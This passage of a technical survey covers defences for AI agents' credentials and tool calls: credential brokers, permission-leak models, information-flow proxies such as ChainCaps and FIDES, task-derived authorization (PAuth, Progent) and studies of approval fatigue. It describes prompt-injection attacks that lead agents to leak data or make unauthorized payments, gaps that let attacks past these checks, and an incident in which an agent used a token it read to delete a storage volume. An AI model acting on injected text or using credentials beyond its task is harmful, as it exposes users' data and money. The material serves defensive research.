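Another approach is to keep credentials where the agent cannot read them. A credential broker is a separate program that holds the keys and makes authenticated calls for the agent. MiniScope uses this approach, as does the design in *Caging the Agents*, which runs each agent in a container, an isolated part of the system, and its broker in a second container. The agent sends the broker a request without a key, and the broker adds the key, forwards the request and returns the response. The broker can also limit the number and size of requests and the services they go to. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the broker but cannot copy the keys and use them elsewhere.

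Kenney and colleagues at Corvic tested the company's broker in September 2026. They ran code in the environment an agent would use and checked whether it could find or leak a credential. All 16 checks had the expected result. The code made an authenticated call to GitHub although no key appeared in its environment variables, the usual credential files or the request it prepared. Three websites that repeat back whatever they receive showed no sign of the key. When the code contacted an unrelated service, the response showed that the request had no credentials, so the broker had not sent the GitHub key there.

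In a second setup, the broker sent a key in the request's header, but the service expected it in the address, so the call failed and did not expose the key. This was a small test of the company's own product. Kenney and colleagues did not test what happens when a service redirects a request to another address, or whether code could capture tokens during an OAuth refresh.

The broker's own permissions still matter. Let A(b) be the set of operations that the broker's credential permits, and P the set of requests that the broker is willing to forward. Through the broker, the agent can reach

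A(b) ∩ P.

If the broker forwards everything, this equals A(b), and the agent can change as much as it could if it held the key. Kenney and colleagues say the same of their product. A token with write authority keeps that authority inside the broker, and an agent that never sees the token can still request a destructive operation. They scored eight threats from 1 to 25 by their own judgement. With the broker, the score for pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15.

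Some designs therefore limit what the agent can do through the broker. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype that offers the agent specific actions instead of general access to a key. The broker checks that each web request has an approved form and keeps a tamper-evident log. The paper includes a plan for testing the prototype against prompt injection and tool misuse.

Ganesan proposes combining a broker with proof of possession, because most brokers still hold bearer tokens that work for anyone who steals them. Nobody has fully built this design, in which the broker keeps a separate key for each service in secure hardware. A person signs a statement of which services and actions the agent may use and until when, and must approve each high-risk action individually. The software around the model identifies the service from the live connection, so text that misleads the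 model about its destination cannot lead to a signature for a different service. The agent can still misuse a service within the signed limits, and the design does not protect against attackers with administrator rights on the computer.

Brokers also gather many credentials in one place. According to Kenney and colleagues, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and apps, disclosed in June 2024 that it had detected unauthorized access to secrets users had stored for their apps. It advised them to replace their keys. The disclosure did not show that the intruder had taken every secret, but all the affected users had to treat theirs as exposed.

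A broker protects only the credentials moved into it. If PocketOS had used one for the agent's staging work, the domain token could still have been in its file, and the agent could have sent it to Railway without going through the broker. An operator who installs a broker also has to remove the old copies or run the agent under an account that cannot read them.

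## Chained calls: when permitted steps add up to a forbidden effect

An agent that holds only the credentials for its task can still combine permitted calls to do something its user wanted to prevent. Suppose the meeting agent may view events and send mail, and the user does not want an event's private notes to reach the guests. The agent reads the event, then emails the guests a summary that repeats the notes. The calendar and mail services accept the calls because the agent's tokens permit them, and the mail service has no information about what the agent read.

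A check on each call approves a sequence of calls c₁ to cₙ whenever

allow(c₁) ∧ allow(c₂) ∧ … ∧ allow(cₙ).

A check that considers only the permission to send gives the same answer whether or not the agent has read the notes, so it must either block every message to the guests or let the notes through. A filter that searches messages for the notes' exact wording misses paraphrases.

Flaws that depend on several tools are common. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 popular open-source agent applications and confirmed 365 flaws across 19 of them. Of those flaws, 302 needed more than one tool. The researchers triggered the flaws deliberately, so the count doesn't measure how often anyone exploits them.

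### Whether a right can leak

Researchers studied a version of this problem in operating systems in the 1970s. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, started from the access matrix, or table of permissions, and added commands that change it. A command tests whether certain rights are present, and if they are, it adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys programs and objects. A calendar's sharing feature could be a command of this kind:

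```
share(owner, colleague, calendar):
    if owner has "own" on calendar
    then give colleague "view" on calendar
```

They asked whether some sequence of commands, run from a given starting table, can put a particular right in a cell that did not contain it. If no sequence can, the table is safe for that right. They advised removing trusted programs from the table before asking, because an owner can always give a right away on purpose, which would make the answer uninformative.

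Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. Their proof builds a set of commands that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape:

1. Each program in the table represents one cell of the tape, and each program owns the next, which puts the cells in order.
2. A right that a program holds over itself records the symbol in its cell. Another such right marks the machine's current position and state.
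3. Each command carries out one step of the machine by deleting some rights and adding others. If the machine moves past the last cell, a command creates a new program.
4. The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state.

No algorithm can always determine whether this right will appear, because such an algorithm could also determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is known to be impossible.

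In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li (2006) corrected two errors in the 1976 paper that don't affect its main result. They also proved that the question remains undecidable for a specific program and a specific object. This is closer to what an operator would ask, such as whether this agent can ever get write access to this calendar.

### What undecidability means for a fixed set of APIs

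Despite this result, it may still be possible to prove that a particular agent's setup is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare the situation to that of grammars. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people have proved that the grammars of particular programming languages are not.

The question is easy to answer for many agents. If none of an agent's calls can create accounts, issue tokens or change who has access to what, the table never changes and no right can leak. This is true of an agent that can only view events and send mail.

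The question gets harder if calls can change rights. Suppose an agent's calls can add or remove two kinds of rights that 10 programs may hold over 20 objects, but cannot create new programs or objects. A table of these rights has 10 × 20 × 2 = 400 entries, each present or absent, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible tables. Because this number is finite, an algorithm can answer the question, but there are too many tables to examine one by one. Harrison and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete when no command can create anything, so the time needed probably grows exponentially in the worst case.

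Undecidability becomes relevant when calls can also create programs or objects without limit. Fixing the set of commands then does not always make the problem decidable. Harrison and colleagues showed that there is a single set of commands for which no algorithm can decide, for every starting table, whether a given permission can leak. An app that can create OAuth permission grants, like the one in Xu's analysis of Microsoft Graph, meets some of these conditions. Its case may still be decidable, because the actual service's rules may be simple enough to analyse.

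A system can also be safe in the 1976 sense and still leak the private notes. The meeting agent had permission to read and send from the start, so the leak adds no right to the table. To model the leak, an analyst would have to add commands that represent copying data.

### The take-grant model

*A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (Jones, Lipton and Snyder, 1976) presented a specific system whose security an algorithm can decide quickly. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) describes the take-grant model as a response to the undecidability result. The model gives up generality by fixing the rules in advance.

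The model is a diagram in which arrows represent rights. Some points are programs, which can act, and others are passive objects such as files. There are four rules:

| Rule | What program X may do |
|---|---|
| Take | If X has the "take" right over Y, copy any of Y's rights to itself |
| Grant | If X has the "grant" right over Y, give Y any right that X has |
| Create | Make a new program or object and hold any rights over it |
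| Remove | Give up rights that it holds |

The PocketOS deletion fits the take rule. The agent's access to the file that held the token amounted to a "take" right over the token, and by reading the file the agent gained the token's right to delete the volume.

If every point in the diagram is a program and all of them cooperate, P can obtain a right over Q exactly when some program already has that right and a path of "take" or "grant" arrows connects P to that program. The arrows can point either way, because cooperating programs can create intermediaries to pass rights in the opposite direction. The conditions are more complicated when the diagram includes passive objects, such as files, which cannot take part in an exchange. In both cases, the time needed to check whether P can obtain the right grows only in proportion to the size of the diagram, even though programs may create new objects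 without limit.

Assuming that every program cooperates fully is pessimistic, so Snyder also defined theft, in which P gets a right that none of its original holders grants. An original holder may still help in other ways, because someone might trick it into doing so, much like a confused deputy. Snyder also showed how to calculate the smallest number of programs that must take part. For a system of agents, that number would indicate how many of them an attacker needs to mislead.

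The fast test applies to web APIs only as far as their rules resemble these four. The model has no rule for a service that requires the user's approval, ends a right after an hour or accepts one right only together with another. An analyst could leave out such conditions and get a cautious answer, because adding them cannot create a path to a right where none exists without them. But the diagram has to include every arrow, and at PocketOS it would have lacked the arrow that mattered because nobody knew about it.

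### Two safe permissions and one forbidden result

Spera (2026) argues in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that checking the parts of an AI system separately cannot guarantee that the whole is safe. Spera uses "capability" to mean anything a system can do, such as querying a database, rather than an unforgeable token. Rules describe which capabilities together lead to another. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), contains A and everything that follows from it when the rules are applied repeatedly. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

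The proof needs only three abilities. In the meeting example, let u₁ be reading the private notes, u₂ be emailing the guests, and f be the forbidden result, disclosing the notes to the guests. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together lead to f. Then

```
cl({u₁})     = {u₁}
cl({u₂})     = {u₂}
cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}
```

An agent with only one of the two abilities is safe. Two agents that each have a different one are unsafe if they can work together, and so is one agent that gains both through separate approvals. This failure requires a rule with at least two prerequisites. If every rule had only one, anything that followed from the combined set would already follow from one of the original sets, so combining safe sets would always be safe.

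Spera acknowledges that the mathematical observation is not new and that security researchers have studied combinations of privileges for decades. The contribution is a formal treatment for AI agents. It assumes that somebody has listed every rule, that a system keeps any ability it gains, and that a result follows whenever all its prerequisites are present. Under these assumptions, an algorithm can compute the closure in time proportional to the size of the rules. The theorem is an argument against approving components one at a time, but an operator who knows the rules can check the combination quickly.

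The framework also supports least privilege, because every subset of a safe set of abilities is safe. Withholding an ability can therefore never make a forbidden result possible. For an agent that only summarises a calendar, withholding mail access is the simplest way to prevent the chain.

Spera found rules with several prerequisites in 42.6% of 900 recorded tool sequences from two benchmarks. Most of these combinations are presumably harmless, such as a booking that requires both a price and a visa check. An automatic procedure identified the prerequisites in one benchmark, and Spera had not yet tested it on independent data.

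The rule in the example is also too broad for many tasks. It treats any agent that can read notes and send mail as unsafe, although most of the agent's messages would contain nothing from the notes. The meeting agent needs both abilities, so a useful limit has to distinguish messages that contain the notes from other messages.

### Limits that travel with the data

Information-flow control tracks where data came from and where it may go. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that use MCP. It aims to prevent "permission laundering", in which restricted data passes through a series of permitted tools and reaches a place it should not.

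In ChainCaps, every piece of data has a budget, which is the set of sinks it may reach. A sink is an operation and a scope, such as sending mail to one particular list. Permission for a wide scope includes the narrower scopes within it, so data that may go anywhere in a reports folder may also go in a subfolder.

ChainCaps runs as a proxy between the agent and its tool servers, and neither needs changes. It relies on a manifest for each tool, a description that somebody writes in advance. The manifests specify the starting budget for data from each source, which sinks a tool can use, and the widest budget that a tool's output may have. The proxy then works as follows:

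1. When data v arrives from a source o, such as a file, its budget B(v) is the starting budget Init(o).
2. When a tool t combines inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the proxy calculates the output's budget:

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ).

3. Before a tool sends or changes anything, the proxy determines which sink the call requires, Req(t, a), from its arguments a. It also determines D(a), the set of data that contributed to those arguments. It allows the call only if

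Req(t, a) ∈ ⋂ B(x), taken over every x in D(a).

4. If the call fails this test, the proxy blocks it unless it comes with a signed exception, which works once and only for that request and that data.

Pass(t) is the widest budget that tool t's output may have. Each intersection can only remove sinks, so budgets never grow along a chain of tools, just as a macaroon's permissions never grow when caveats are added.

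D(a) is hard to determine when a language model is involved, because nobody can tell which parts of the model's input influenced a given word of its output. ChainCaps therefore keeps one budget for the model's whole context, which is the intersection of the budgets of everything the model has read, and applies it to anything the model writes. When Jiang and colleagues turned this feature off, the share of attacks blocked fell by 7 percentage points.

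### The salary summary

Jiang and colleagues give the example of an agent that prepares a summary for executives. It reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarises both and emails the result to a distribution list. The agent has permission for all four calls, but the salary data was meant for internal use.

Suppose the manifests set these budgets:

| Item | May be shown to the user | May be emailed to the list |
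|---|---|---|
| Salary spreadsheet | Yes | No |
| Industry benchmarks | Yes | Yes |
| Output of the summary tool, at most | Yes | Yes |

The summary's budget is the intersection of the three:

{show, email} ∩ {show} ∩ {show, email} = {show}.

The email call requires a sink that is not in this budget, so the proxy blocks it. The agent can still show the summary to the user. If the agent had summarised only the benchmarks, the budget would have been {show, email} and the proxy would have allowed the email. The summary and mail tools have the same permissions in both cases, and only the origin of the data differs.

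Budgets can limit changes as well as disclosure. Suppose the meeting agent has a token for editing events, but the manifest allows the agent only to show the user text from strangers' invitations. Once the agent has read such an invitation, the proxy blocks any edit the model writes, because the edit inherits the invitation's budget. A stranger's text therefore cannot cause a calendar change through this proxy. The same limit stops the agent from adding the invitation to the calendar even when the user asks, unless someone approves an exception.

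### Why budgets cannot grow along a chain

Jiang and colleagues prove what they call a non-amplification theorem. Let O(a) be all the sources that contributed, directly or through other tools, to the arguments of a call. If the proxy allows the call without an exception, then

Req(t, a) ∈ Init(o) for every source o in O(a).

Data fresh from a source has exactly that source's starting budget. The budget of each later piece of data is an intersection of sets that include the budgets of all its inputs, so it cannot contain a sink that any input lacked. However many tools the data passes through, its budget stays within the starting budget of every source it came from. The check at the sink requires Req(t, a) to be in the budget of everything that contributed to the call, so Req(t, a) must also be in the starting budget of every source behind the call.

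The theorem's guarantee depends on the budgets someone chose. If the manifest allowed the salary data to go to the distribution list, the proxy would send it. The theorem also assumes that the proxy can monitor every movement of data and that the manifests describe the tools correctly.

### How well ChainCaps worked

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 82 tasks with five models, running each task three times with the proxy and three times without it. In 56 tasks, an attack or a risky combination of tools could send restricted data to a forbidden sink. The other 26 were legitimate work, which the agents always completed when the proxy was off.

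| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | Attack success with ChainCaps | Legitimate tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

The proxy cut attack success from 25–68% to 0–4.8%, while completion of legitimate tasks stayed at 96–100%. It added a median of 0.13 milliseconds to each call. The researchers chose tasks that concentrate on dangerous combinations, so the rates without the proxy are a poor guide to ordinary work. They counted an attack as successful if data reached, or helped to authorise, a sink outside its budget. The test therefore measures how well the proxy enforces budgets, but not whether people would choose the right ones.

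A separate test suggests that choosing them is the hardest part:

| Who or what guided the manifests | Attacks blocked | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100% | 100% |
| Checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive first attempt | 27.3% | 50% |

The naive manifests let most attacks through and stopped half of the legitimate work. An easy mistake would be to list a web-page tool only as a source, although the address it requests can also carry data out. Jiang and colleagues wrote a program to check for common errors, such as overly wide scopes. For tools without a complete manifest, the proxy predicts which ones are sinks from their names and descriptions. It found all the sinks in the researchers' sample but also flagged many harmless tools.

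Most of the attacks that still succeeded used routes the proxy could not fully monitor. If a tool runs commands on the computer, the proxy can monitor the call but not how data moves between programs inside it. Data can also go into a script that another program runs later. A malicious tool server could leave an effect out of its manifest. Jiang and colleagues suggest adding limits in the operating system or the network here. The same gap appears if the user passes a summary to a program outside the proxy, since the budget does not go with it.

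The context budget also blocks harmless work. After the agent reads the salary spreadsheet, everything the model writes inherits the spreadsheet's limits, so a message to the same list about Friday's lunch fails too. The proxy wrongly blocked 45% of a set of difficult legitimate tasks. Resetting the context budget between tasks lowered this to 20%, but the reset is safe only if the old material is also removed from the model's context.

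### What FIDES and CaMeL track

Two earlier systems track other properties of data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that gives each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carl may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both:

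{Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ben, Carl} = {Ben}.

Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. A policy may require that the agent's context contained no untrusted data when it decided on a consequential action, such as a payment. It may also require that every recipient of a message is allowed to read its contents.

Under a simple version of these rules, reading one email from a stranger would block every consequential action for the rest of the task. FIDES avoids some of this by putting untrusted text in a variable, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading. A separate model without tools can read the variable and answer a limited question, such as whether the email asks for a meeting. The planner receives only a yes or no, so hostile text has little influence on it. The separate model can also extract the date and guests into another variable for the calendar tool.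 Hostile text could still make those details wrong without being able to change which tool the planner chooses.

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, also separates planning from untrusted data by isolating control flow (which actions the agent takes) from data flow (*From Agent Traces to Trust*, 2026). *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on the results that tools return, while under FIDES the agent can read those results in full if it accepts tighter limits on what it may do afterwards.

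| System | What it tracks | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| ChainCaps | The sinks that each piece of data may reach | Calls that would take data outside its budget |
| FIDES | Whether data is trusted and who may read it | Consequential actions influenced by untrusted data, and messages to people who may not read the contents |
| CaMeL | Which data came from outside, separately from the plan | Changes to the plan because of what a tool returned |

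With its policies on, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. The benchmark's scoring counted three runs as successful attacks, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and found no real violation. The policies also reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed. Kolluri and colleagues report that systems such as FIDES and CaMeL reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. With GPT-4o, completion of banking tasks fell from 98.8% for an unprotected agent to 52.5% for FIDES. Many of those tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. A better model can make fewer mistakes with variables but still cannot complete tasks that the policy forbids.

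Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison overstates the drawbacks of tracking, because operators of an unprotected agent would usually have a person approve its consequential actions. They counted the approvals each design needed across AgentDojo's tasks. With o3-mini, an agent without tracking needed 48.2 on average, while FIDES needed 18.8 and completed about as many tasks. Without anyone to approve actions, the agent without tracking completed 24.3% of tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%. Their own design, Prudentia, which gives the planner information about the labels and policies, completed 59.1%.

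Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user answers once instead of ten times. But a user who overlooks a hostile instruction in the email vouches for that too. The experiments assumed, without testing it, that people approve correctly.

Jiang and colleagues replayed recorded attacks against ChainCaps and a simplified version of FIDES that gives each piece of data a single label. On the GPT-5.1 recordings, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% and the simplified FIDES blocked 16.1%. The comparison is weak evidence about FIDES itself, because the full system has lists of readers that shrink by intersection, much as budgets do. Jiang and colleagues also make a narrower theoretical argument. With m independent sinks, there are 2ᵐ possible sets of permitted sinks, so a system with one simple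 label per item would need 2ᵐ labels to distinguish them, while a budget needs only m yes-or-no entries.

### Influence without copying

Data can affect what an agent does even if none of it appears in a call. Suppose the meeting agent reads a private note saying whether a project will close. If the project will close, the agent cancels Thursday's meeting; otherwise, it moves the meeting to Friday. The cancellation contains no words from the note, but a guest who knows how the agent decides can work out what the note said. This is called an implicit flow. Costa and colleagues guarantee only that FIDES controls explicit flows, in which the data itself moves. They say that ruling out implicit flows too would essentially mean banning any publicly visible action after the agent has read something private. ChainCaps also provides no guarantee about influence through a model's hidden state.

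*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested how much this matters, using scenarios in which the researchers knew whether outside data had influenced an action. A version of FIDES missed 23 of 40 implicit flows and wrongly flagged 94 of 140 cases in which the outside data had no influence. The researchers' own tracker, NeuroTaint, missed 3 of the 40 and wrongly flagged 1 of the 140. They designed both the tracker and the comparison, and test results like these don't provide the kind of guarantee that the non-amplification theorem gives for explicit flows.

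Tracking data also does not catch mistakes an agent makes when it misunderstands a legitimate request. Kolluri and colleagues exclude such errors from their security guarantees. If the user asks the agent to move Thursday's meeting and it moves Wednesday's, the call may still pass because all its data may come from trusted sources and go to permitted sinks.

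## Checking each call against the task

A calendar service cannot detect that an agent has moved the wrong meeting, because it never receives the user's request. Banks have the same problem with payments. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a gap between operators and operations. An operator is a kind of action, such as a transfer, and an operation is an operator with specific values, such as a transfer of $100 to Bob. OAuth scopes usually permit operators, so a user who wants an agent to pay Bob $100 has to let it transfer any amount to anyone.

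### Why finer scopes leave a gap

A bank could offer narrower scopes, such as one for transfers of up to $500. Sharma and colleagues object that a payment has several values, so the number of scopes multiplies. With 50 payees and 20 amount ranges, the bank would need 1,000 scopes, and each would still permit amounts the user did not request.

Rich authorization requests and macaroon caveats avoid this problem because either can specify an exact payee and amount. But some values aren't known yet when the user gives permission. If the user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a credit card balance, the agent can't determine the amount until it looks up the balance, perhaps at another bank. The user could approve the payment once the agent calculates it, but would then have to check the calculation. A task with several such steps would need several approvals.

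### How PAuth derives the expected call

PAuth, a system by Sharma and colleagues, treats the task itself as the permission. Each service determines from the task which calls it should receive. In their main example, a user asks an agent to check the balance of a Citi credit card and, if it is over $1,000, to pay a quarter of it from a Chase account.

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent cannot alter it, and both banks receive a copy.
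2. A language model at each bank translates the task into a short program. This model sees only the task and descriptions of the available tools, so hostile text that the agent reads later cannot reach it.
3. Ordinary software extracts the part of the program that determines each call to that bank. Sharma and colleagues call this part a slice. Chase's slice amounts to:

```
let balance = Citi.getBalance(card)
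require balance > 1000
Chase.transfer(from: Chase account, to: card, amount: balance / 4)
```

4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns 1,200 in an envelope, which is a signed record of the value and the call that produced it.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 to the card and attaches the envelope.
6. Chase verifies Citi's signature, checks that 1,200 is more than 1,000, and calculates 1,200 / 4 = 300. The amount and the payee both match the slice, so Chase makes the transfer.

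If hostile text leads the agent to request $301 or send the $300 to someone else, Chase asks the user about that specific transfer. The agent cannot justify a larger payment by inventing a balance, because it cannot forge Citi's signature.

In general, let v₁ to vₙ be the signed values from earlier calls. The slice gives a formula fᵢ for each argument and a condition g for the whole call. The service accepts a call with arguments a₁ to aₖ only if

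g(v₁, …, vₙ) is true, and aᵢ = fᵢ(v₁, …, vₙ) for every i.

The same method can enforce a chain of conditions across services. In another example, the user asks the agent to buy the cheapest item in a shop if it costs less than $80. The bank's slice requires signed evidence that the item met the budget and that the shop added it to the cart. The payment must also equal the cart total, which the task doesn't state.

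A service cannot calculate a value that depends on a model's reading of a document. If the task is to email the balance to the third address in a contacts file, PAuth marks the address as unpredictable, and the mail service asks the user. The agent can avoid this question by looking up the address first and submitting a rewritten task that includes it, highlighted for the user to check.

### PAuth's results and assumptions

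Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark of 100 tasks, mostly from AgentDojo. After running each task, they sent calls that departed from it by changing a value, using an unrelated tool or skipping a condition. There were 634 of these calls.

| Wording of the tasks | Tasks completed without asking the user | Departing calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Rewritten to include every detail | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

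"Stopped" means the service asked the user, who could still have approved the call. GPT-4.1 translated the tasks in the main runs, and three other models made no errors on the parts of the benchmark they were given. Translation cost $0.002 to $0.038 per task on average, depending on the model.

The perfect score for completed tasks depends on the rewriting. One original task asked the agent to update a rent payment, and the rewritten version added the payment's subject line and new amount. People's own requests are probably closer to the originals. Even a task that PAuth can translate may be ambiguous. In one task, a user asks for a refund of the 10.00 that a friend has just sent, and the slice takes the first incoming payment of that amount. If two people had each sent 10.00, the bank could authorize a refund to the wrong person without asking the user.

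PAuth also assumes that the service's model translates the task correctly. Sharma and colleagues argue that errors would mostly be harmless, because the service flags every call that no rule permits, and a wrong rule would let a bad call through only if it happened to match that call's exact values. A faulty translation is very unlikely to produce an attacker's account number, so the argument is convincing for that case, but it is less convincing when the agent and the service share a misunderstanding. If both models take "balance" to mean the last statement's balance, and the user meant the current one, the agent will request exactly the payment that the faulty slice permits. Two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found no mistakes, but Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks were favourable.

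Servers must also report their own data accurately. Citi's signature proves that Citi reported a balance of $1,200, but not that the balance is correct. A shop that raised its price between the search and the checkout could receive the higher amount. Sharma and colleagues treat these as business disputes that would exist without an agent. They also leave it to each service to stop an agent from reusing a permitted call in another session. None of the 634 calls repeated a correct payment, which an agent might do by mistake if the reply to the first payment was lost.

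For a task that only asks for a summary, the slices would contain no writes, so any attempt to change data would go to the user. This is stricter than a read-only scope because it also limits which data the agent can read. But the limit applies only at services that run the check, and an agent with a stored token for an unprotected endpoint could bypass it. Every participating service also has to see the whole task, so a bank might learn about emails the user wants the agent to send.

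### Progent's rules for tools and arguments

PAuth needs each service to cooperate or to sit behind a trusted proxy. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead puts the check between the agent and its tools. Its rules allow or forbid tool calls according to their arguments, and it blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

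| Stage | What the rules allow | How the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| The user gives the task | Searching for Alice's email | The model writes the rule from the request |
| The list asks for a summary of recent mail on Slack | Also reading recent mail, looking up the user's Slack name and sending Slack messages | Someone has to approve it |
| The agent finds the user's Slack name | Slack messages to that name only | Automatically |
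| A recent email contains an instruction to forward the inbox | No change, so sending email remains blocked | The approver can refuse any request to add it |

If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Progent uses a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to determine whether a rule change would add permissions. Hostile text may corrupt the rules the model writes, but it cannot add a permission without someone's approval. This resembles the subset rule for capability tokens, except that Progent's permissions can grow again with that approval.

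In the revised version of the paper, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% succeeded with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These tests used GPT-4o and automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the first set of rules alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, and only 6% of later updates were requests for more permission. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the rules, but Shi and colleagues assumed that this person understood security and would, for example, refuse to let the agent send money to unrestricted recipients.

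Progent did less well in another team's test. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted rerun on AgentDojo in which 24 of 629 attacks succeeded (3.8%) and the agent completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks. CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted data, stopped every attack in the same comparison but completed only 29 tasks. Some of the gap between the two Progent results may come from the adaptation, and Shi and colleagues had also excluded two attack goals they considered unrealistic.

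Progent's rules can specify a payee and an amount, so they too can authorize an operation, but they have no counterpart to PAuth's envelopes. In the credit card example, Progent's model would have to read the balance, divide it by four and write a rule that allows a payment of $300. If hostile text led the model to write $3,000, and the previous rule had allowed any amount, the solver would accept the new rule without anyone's approval because it would still be narrower. Progent also leaves the service's own permissions unchanged, so its limits apply only to calls that pass through Progent.

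### Separating a misled model from a harmful action

An attack can fail because the model ignored the hostile instruction or because a permission check refused the resulting call. A single success rate does not distinguish the two. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measures them separately. Let I be the set of requests that the task authorizes and q the request that the model chooses. The model is compromised if

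q ∉ I,

and harm occurs if q ∉ I and the service carries out q. A permission check can prevent the harm without making the model any less compromised.

Most evaluations run the model again for each defence, so the model might choose a deletion in one run and a harmless read in the next. Hagverdiyev's method, paired replay, removes this variation:

1. The model receives a task and retrieves some material that contains a hostile instruction.
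2. It chooses one request, which the test software records.
3. The software resets the simulated service and submits this same request under each of four authorization conditions.

One condition used a token with no limits on actions or resources. A second used a token that listed the actions and resources the task needed. The other two had the same limits as the second, but one added DPoP's proof of possession and the other had a separate policy program check each request.

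Five small open-weight models each ran 128 scenarios, ten times per scenario, with simulated files, calendars, mail and payments.

| Model | Requests outside the task | Carried out with the broad token | Carried out under any of the three limited conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 | 0 |
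| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 | 0 |
| Total | 2,054 | 1,649 | 0 |

With the broad token, 8.9–37.8% of valid decisions led to harm, depending on the model. Another 405 forbidden requests failed even with that token, for reasons unrelated to the limits. Testing only the limited tokens might have made it look as if the limits stopped these requests too. Two further harmful actions were unrelated to a hostile instruction, since one model acted before reading it and the other action occurred in a control run without one.

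As Hagverdiyev points out, any correctly working check should produce these zeros. They do not measure how often an operator would set the right limits, because the researcher wrote the limits for every task. DPoP made no difference because these scenarios did not involve stolen tokens. In a smaller test on six AgentDojo tasks, attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with the broad token and none of 24 with the limited one. The agent completed only five of the runs with the broad token and six with the limited one, and in several runs it never reached the hostile text.

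These limits covered actions and resources, but not how often the agent could act. In an earlier pilot, an agent with a limited token made a legitimate payment twice. Preventing the second payment requires a record of earlier ones. Refusing a call can also leave the task unfinished. After a refusal, the models' next step was safe in 54–100% of cases, but the study did not check whether they eventually gave a correct answer.

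### Asking the user

When PAuth or Progent cannot match a call to the task, the user may have to decide whether to allow it. Commercial agents also rely on user confirmation. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator asked users to confirm actions with real consequences, required them to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some tasks. Anthropic and Perplexity, according to the same document, identified approval fatigue as a central weakness. People who see many prompts get used to them and approve actions without looking closely.

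The largest body of evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's coding agent. Users approved 97% of the agent's permission prompts, although they rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Most of the prompts were probably for safe commands, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

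Anthropic was testing its own product and using the results to justify a change to it. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than in their own projects. Even so, the fall during sessions is what one would expect from approval fatigue. The classifier still missed about one dangerous command in nine, and Anthropic continues to recommend human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

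Showing users the exact values in a call helps but doesn't solve the problem. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 people to make 12 approval decisions each, with one of four kinds of prompt. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
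| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact values as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

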